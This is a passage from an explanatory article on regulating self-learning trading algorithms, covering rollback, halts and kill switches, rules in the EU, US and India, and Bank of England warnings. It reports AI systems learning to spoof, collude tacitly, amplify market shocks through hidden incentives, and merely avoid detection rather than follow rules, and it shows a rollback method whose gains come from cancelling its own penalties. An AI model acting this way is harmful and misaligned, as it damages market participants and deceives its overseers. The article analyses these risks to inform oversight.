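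Rolling back one system does not erase what other traders have learned. A rival that has found a way to trigger the system's buying can try it again, and the restored policy may have the same weakness. If two market-making systems have learned to keep their spreads wide and only one is rolled back, it may relearn this from the other's quotes.

### A program that really can take back its moves

*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) describes a method that appears to offer much more than a checkpoint, which restores only the policy. After each action, the program compares the outcome with the expected one. If the outcome is bad enough, the program lowers its estimate for that action and returns the simulated world to its previous state.

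In one test, a taxi on a five-by-five grid has to collect a passenger and take them to a destination. The taxi loses 1 point for each step and 10 for each illegal attempt to pick up or drop off, and it gains 20 for a delivery. The table gives averages per episode over 100,000 episodes.

| | Ordinary Q-learning | With rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | −1,652.93 | −567.09 |
| Illegal actions | 110.2 | 0.07 |
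| Rollbacks | None | 111.5 |
| Steps | 682 | 699 |
| Successful deliveries | 99.4% | 98.5% |

The reward improved by 65.7 per cent with rollback, but the program seems to have attempted about as many illegal actions as it did without it. The published averages are consistent only if an undone action carries no penalty, not even the one point deducted for each step. If each of the 111.5 undone actions had carried the usual 10-point penalty, the average reward would have been about −1,682, slightly worse than without rollback. The gain therefore comes mainly from cancelling the penalties for mistakes rather than from learning to avoid them.

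A trading system that buys 1,000 shares by mistake can sell them, but the sale is a new trade at a new price and does not cancel the cost of the mistake. Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that the ability to return to a previous state, which their method uses, can be hard to provide in real systems, and that their results come from simple simulated tasks. A trading firm could still use the method in a market simulator, where undoing a trade is easy. The firm would have to penalise the system for mistakes even when they are undone, or the system could still make them in the live market.

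### When stopping is itself dangerous

Halting can also cause harm. A market maker that stops quoting leaves other traders with fewer buyers and sellers, as happened in many individual shares in 2010. The firm itself may hold a position it can no longer hedge. The PRA tells firms to plan for a malfunction that stops trading, because it could push their exposure over their limits or cause them to fail to meet their obligations.

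The danger grows if similar systems stop together. Suppose ten market makers each bid for 1,000 shares at every one-cent step. A sale of 20,000 shares then uses up the bids at two steps. If all ten leave, there may be no price. If each switches to a fallback that bids for a fifth of its usual size, the same sale is still possible but expensive, because it uses up the bids at ten steps.

This is a good reason not to make a complete halt the automatic response to every alarm. Freezing learning avoids the problem because it leaves all the system's quotes in place, and restricting the system to trades that reduce its position keeps part of its trading in the market. This caution about complete halts is consistent with the British rules, which require firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions.

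Fallbacks can deepen a price fall when many firms' systems sell at once. If ten market makers are all long and each fallback sells 1,000 shares a second, together they sell 10,000 a second into a falling market. Each firm could cap its sales at a percentage of normal volume and refuse to sell below a set price, although it would then hold the position for longer. Normal volume is a safer basis for the cap than the latest minute's volume, which the selling program in the 2010 flash crash used.

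Firms can also make simultaneous halts less likely by using alarms that respond to their own system, such as its divergence from a frozen copy, rather than to the whole market. But systems that learn quickly from the same shock may all diverge from their copies at once, so this helps most when firms' systems learn at different speeds.

The case for a complete halt is strongest when the system is the main source of disorder. In 37 stocks, Knight's mistaken trades made up more than half of the volume, so stopping them would have removed false demand and supply rather than useful liquidity. An exchange-wide pause, unlike one firm's exit, also prevents everyone else from trading at the bad prices. In 2010, a five-second pause was enough for the E-mini to steady.

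The harm from a halt also depends on how long it lasts. The PRA expects a person to authorise the restart and the firm to name in advance who can do so. A restored system can resume trading at small size with learning off, which brings some of its quotes back while staff continue to investigate. If they find that the market had changed and the system was right to adapt, they can deploy the saved copy of the adapted policy instead of the old one.

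## Regulation: how rules treat a system that changes after approval

When a regulator, an exchange or a firm's own manager approves a trading algorithm, they approve its current version. In November 2026 KVR Murty of India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), asked how to approve a strategy that rewrites itself. Suppose a manager approves an adaptive market maker that starts trading at 8 am and updates ten times a second. By noon it has made 144,000 updates and is trading on a policy that nobody has tested, although its learning code is the same code the manager approved.

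How a rule treats a trading system that changes after approval depends on whether the rule applies to the system's code, its current policy or only its orders. The main European, American and Indian rules differ on this.

### Europe: testing before a "substantial update"

Since 2018, the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has applied to firms that trade by algorithm, and the British rules on staged release and throttles derive from it. The table lists the regulation's main duties and how online learning affects each one.

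| Duty | What the firm has to do | Effect of online learning |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test an algorithm before deployment or a substantial update, and have a designated person authorise it | The tested policy may last only minutes |
| Controlled deployment | Set limits in advance on instruments, orders, positions and venues | None, if the learner cannot change the limits |
| Change records | Record each material change to the software, with its date and nature and the people who made and approved it | Nobody makes or approves a learned update |
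| Annual self-assessment | Review and validate its algorithms, and stress-test its systems at twice their busiest level of the past six months | At ten updates a second, a year produces nearly 60 million versions |
| Kill functionality | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders at once | It works on any version but does not stop the learning |
| Real-time alerts | Generate an alert within five seconds of the relevant event | Gradual drift may have no obvious "event" |

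The five-second rule is less demanding than it looks. At a loss of $2,000 a second, a five-second delay costs $10,000, which most trading firms could bear. But the five seconds are counted from the event, such as an order that triggers an exchange's circuit breaker. If the event is a statistical test passing its threshold, a firm could comply even though the test took half an hour to reach that threshold.

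Whether a learned update needs testing depends on whether it is "substantial", a word the Regulation does not define. A sensible reading would compare the current policy with the last one a person approved and require a new test once the difference passes a set limit. If every update counted as substantial, a firm would need 234,000 authorisations a day, which would effectively ban online learning, while if none did, one test could cover a system for a year, however far its policy moved. The Regulation partly supports this reading, because it requires a deeper review for a larger change. It also requires testing methods that ensure an algorithm does not behave in an unintended manner, and a firm that tested only the starting policy would struggle to show that its methods ensure this.

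The EU's AI Act deals more directly with high-risk systems that continue to learn after release: changes that the provider defined in advance and included in the initial assessment do not count as a substantial modification. This provision doesn't cover trading algorithms, which are not on the Act's high-risk list, but financial regulators could borrow the idea. A firm might get approval for a market maker to widen or narrow its quotes by up to 20 per cent and to cancel up to 10 per cent of its orders in a set of recorded market situations. A version that cancelled 12 per cent would need a new test.

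The firm would then have to test the learning process as well as the starting policy, for instance by running the learner through simulated crashes and examining what it learned from each. These tests would still miss changes in behaviour that arise in situations nobody had thought to include.

### The United States: controls on orders

The requirements of the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, mostly don't depend on which version of a trading system is running. The rule applies to brokers that have access to a market or give customers access. They must have controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders that look erroneous because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, with some exceptions. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

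The rule does not require anyone to test an algorithm, so a learned update triggers no new duty. This helps when the system changes quickly, because the same limits apply to the first order of the day and to one sent after 144,000 updates. But small false bids can pass these limits, and the rule leaves them largely to surveillance after the trade.

Regulatory Notice 15-09 from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, recommends that firms track new trading code and material changes to existing code, and review test results before approving them. A learned update changes the system's weights but not its code, so a firm could follow the wording closely and never review the update.

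### India: registering the algorithm again

SEBI's circular of February 2025 on algorithmic trading by retail investors comes closest to approving each algorithm individually. Brokers need an exchange's permission for each algorithm they offer, and again for any change to it. Every order carries an identifier that links it to the algorithm, and exchanges must be able to shut off a particular algorithm.

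The circular is stricter about "black box" algorithms, whose logic users cannot see or reproduce. Their providers must register as research analysts and keep a research report on each algorithm. If the logic changes, the provider must register the algorithm again.

Taken literally, this requirement would rule out online learning for retail customers if a new set of weights counts as new logic. If "logic" means only the learning method, a provider could register once and never have to do so again. The identifier stays the same while the policy changes, so investigators could tell which system sent a suspicious order but would need the firm's checkpoints to find out which version sent it.

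In June 2025 SEBI consulted on wider guidelines for AI in securities markets, including testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards. It is unclear whether SEBI has issued a final version. Continuous monitoring suits an adaptive system better than repeated registration, but a regulator would still have to decide how much a system can change through learning before it needs a new approval.

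### Jonathan Hall's argument

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, set out the regulatory case for concern in May 2024 in *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). The committee looks for threats to the financial system as a whole. Hall describes two imaginary trading systems built on deep neural networks, and stresses that this is a thought experiment about the future and that the views are his own.

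The first system looks for assets whose market price differs from their fair value. Over a long calm period it outperforms human traders, who lose their capital and leave the market, which becomes more efficient but less able to absorb a shock. Hall worries that a tiny change in prices might abruptly turn the system's signal from "buy" to "strong sell", much as a few altered pixels can make an image classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. Hall also worries that the system might fail to adjust when the market suddenly changes.

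Learning during use could help with the second worry, but Hall argues that the system may then adjust too aggressively to new information. He gives catastrophic forgetting as the extreme case and thinks current networks handle the trade-off between stability and adaptation worse than people do. He concludes that trading algorithms need internal stop limits and human oversight, including a kill switch.

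Hall's other system studies what traders are about to do. It may learn that sudden imbalances between buyers and sellers are profitable, and then that it can make them larger or more likely. At the extreme, it learns that an unstable market offers the biggest profits, so it has an incentive to amplify any shock. Hall says this incentive could stay hidden on normal days and "suddenly manifest in destabilising behaviour" when a shock arrives.

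A system that starts behaving harmfully during a shock may appear to have learned the behaviour within minutes, but it could have learned it weeks earlier. In that case, freezing learning when the shock began would not prevent the behaviour, and an earlier checkpoint might contain the same policy. Testing the system on recorded crashes on a calm day would be more useful. Hall similarly wants stress tests that search for hidden incentives to amplify shocks, and wants firms to repeat them because a system's reactions can change through forgetting or the influence of other learning systems.

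He also suggests training systems on the regulatory rule book, in the way some language models are trained to follow a written set of principles. But a system could forget these rules, just as it can forget how to trade, so managers would have to keep reinforcing them and check whether the system had learned to comply or only to avoid detection. This training can complement fixed limits outside the learner but can't replace them, because those limits stay in place however the learner is updated.

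Hall holds the manager responsible throughout, including when a firm chooses a complex model over a simpler one and the difference between them causes harm. In his view, the manager is not excused because the model behaved differently from a simplified explanation of it. He describes a safer option that he understood firms were already using, in which deep learning finds new trading signals and a more predictable algorithm trades on them.

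In October 2025 Hall told MPs that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In a speech to a quantitative finance workshop on 11 November 2026, listed in the Bank's *Speeches* feed as *Principals and Agents*, he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The speech makes a plausible case that these failures could happen, but it gives no evidence of how fast a system would learn to cause them.

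### A kill switch for the whole market

In June 2026, the Bank's Sarah Breeden argued in *Agents of change* that AI agents could amplify volatility if they respond similarly to the same triggers, especially if their objectives have drifted from the original ones. She asked whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

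This was a research question, not a proposed rule. The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulations that test which features of AI agents lead to herding. Breeden said the work could also explore whether agents' objectives should include public policy goals.

Markets already have a blunt version of such a switch. US exchanges generally pause all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close. This trigger depends only on price, so nobody has to find out first whether a learning system, a coding error or a war caused the fall. To use a switch for faulty AI, someone would have to judge within minutes that the models were at fault, and even the firms running them might not know.

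It would also be hard to stop only the learning systems. EU rules already require trading venues to be able to identify algorithmic orders and tell the algorithms apart, but the labels do not show whether an algorithm learns while it trades. If a regulator added that information, it could order firms to freeze learning but leave their quotes in the market, a milder step than a halt. This would avoid some of the dangers of a sudden halt, but it would not undo harmful policies the systems had already learned.

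A halt in trading might not stop a system from learning. During a 15-minute pause, a system that replays stored trades ten times a second could make 9,000 updates based largely on the crash. It would then return to the market with a policy that nobody had seen. If regulators introduce a market-wide switch, it should freeze learning as well as trading.

By November 2026, the Bank of England had included this concern in its formal assessment of risks. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) states that recent incidents have illustrated how hard it is to align and control both individual agents and groups of them. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee still considers the use of such agents in systemically important functions limited, and wants safeguards to increase with the agents' authority. The committee is also concerned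 about cases where every system does what its owner intended.

In the United States, the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr similarly warned the same month that self-learning algorithms could manipulate and destabilise markets, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. Regulators are preparing for this, but the warnings include no case in which it has happened.

### Who is liable when nobody intended the manipulation

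Simulated agents rewarded only for profit have learned to spoof. If a live system did the same, its owner's liability would depend heavily on whether the legal test is the effect of the orders or someone's intent.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation defines manipulation mainly by its effect. It includes orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, unless the trader had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. A regulator can therefore penalise a firm for spoofing that its system learned, without showing that anyone planned it. Britain kept this approach after leaving the EU. Intent matters more in criminal cases. EU law requires member states to treat manipulation as a crime at least when it is serious and intentional, and the British offence of creating a misleading impression of a market requires that the person intended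 to create that impression.

The US Commodity Exchange Act defines spoofing in futures markets as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. A jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia under this law in 2015 for using a program that placed large orders and quickly cancelled them. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". If a system had learned the same tactic on its own, prosecutors would have no such request to present as evidence of intent.

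Prosecutors would then have to look at what people knew. Suppose a system starts spoofing at 10 am and a surveillance alert reaches the firm the next morning. Under the European approach, the breach began at 10 am. Under the American definition, the case for intent becomes much stronger if someone reads the alert, understands it and leaves the system running. A designer who chose the reward knowing that it had produced spoofing in tests would also have a weak defence.

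A law that depends on intent could encourage a firm to avoid examining its own trading system closely. Duties of supervision reduce this problem because a regulator can enforce them without proving that the firm planned to manipulate the market. Knight Capital paid $12 million in a case about its controls under Rule 15c3-5, although nobody suggested that it had meant to send millions of unwanted orders. The penalty for poor supervision may still be much smaller than the penalty for manipulation.

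Hall's principle holds the manager responsible, but under Britain's regime for senior managers, the regulator still has to show that the manager in charge failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Saved checkpoints, test results and a record of each alarm would help a careful manager show that they took those steps. For a system bought from a supplier, SEBI's circular treats the broker as the principal and the supplier as its agent, so the broker can't simply pass the blame to the supplier.

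Learned collusion is harder to regulate. European and American cartel laws generally apply only when firms have made an agreement or coordinated in some form. Two market makers that separately learn to keep their spreads wide may have done neither, even though their customers pay as much as they would to a cartel. Judging firms by their effect on prices instead would close this gap, but it could also penalise firms whose spreads are wide because the market is risky.

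### Whether the existing rules are enough

The FCA, Britain's conduct regulator, thinks its current powers are enough for now. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs in October 2026 that the priority was to make full use of them, according to Legal 500. The FCA also expects senior managers to be personally responsible for AI systems.

There is a good argument for this view. Rules that do not depend on a particular technology apply to a false bid whether a person, a fixed program or a learning system placed it. Firms cannot escape them by claiming that a system isn't AI, and legislators don't have to rewrite them whenever the technology changes. The position limits and kill switches that firms must already have would limit the harm from many learned faults. Few firms seem to let systems learn their own actions while trading, so a detailed new rule would rest largely on guesses about what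 those systems will look like.

Critics think this leaves regulators reacting too late. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee described the Bank and the FCA's approach as "wait-and-see" and found that it exposed the public to potentially serious harm, Computer Weekly reports. The Bank rejected that description in April and pointed to its scenario analysis and simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). But two months later Breeden said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that more sophisticated ones might be needed. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* calls this a potential shift after years of insistence that existing frameworks were sufficient.

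For a single firm, the existing rules need clarifying more than replacing. Regulators could define a substantial update by how far a system's behaviour has moved since its last approval, including in rare situations, and require firms to keep enough checkpoints to reconstruct the policy behind any suspicious order. Regulators would not have to decide whether a system counts as AI. These requirements would add costs, and a firm that had to stop for a new test in a fast-changing market might be left with an outdated policy.

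Systems that are safe alone can be unstable together, as when two forecasters' purchases push up the same share, and clearer definitions would not solve this problem. Neither firm has a right to inspect the other's system, but a regulator could require both to submit their systems to a shared simulation. The Bank's Project Logos already uses simulated markets to study AI agents that act as portfolio managers, according to Business Quarter. A test of real firms' systems, however, would need their learning rules and rewards, which firms have good commercial reasons to keep secret. The regulator would also have to repeat the test as the systems learned.
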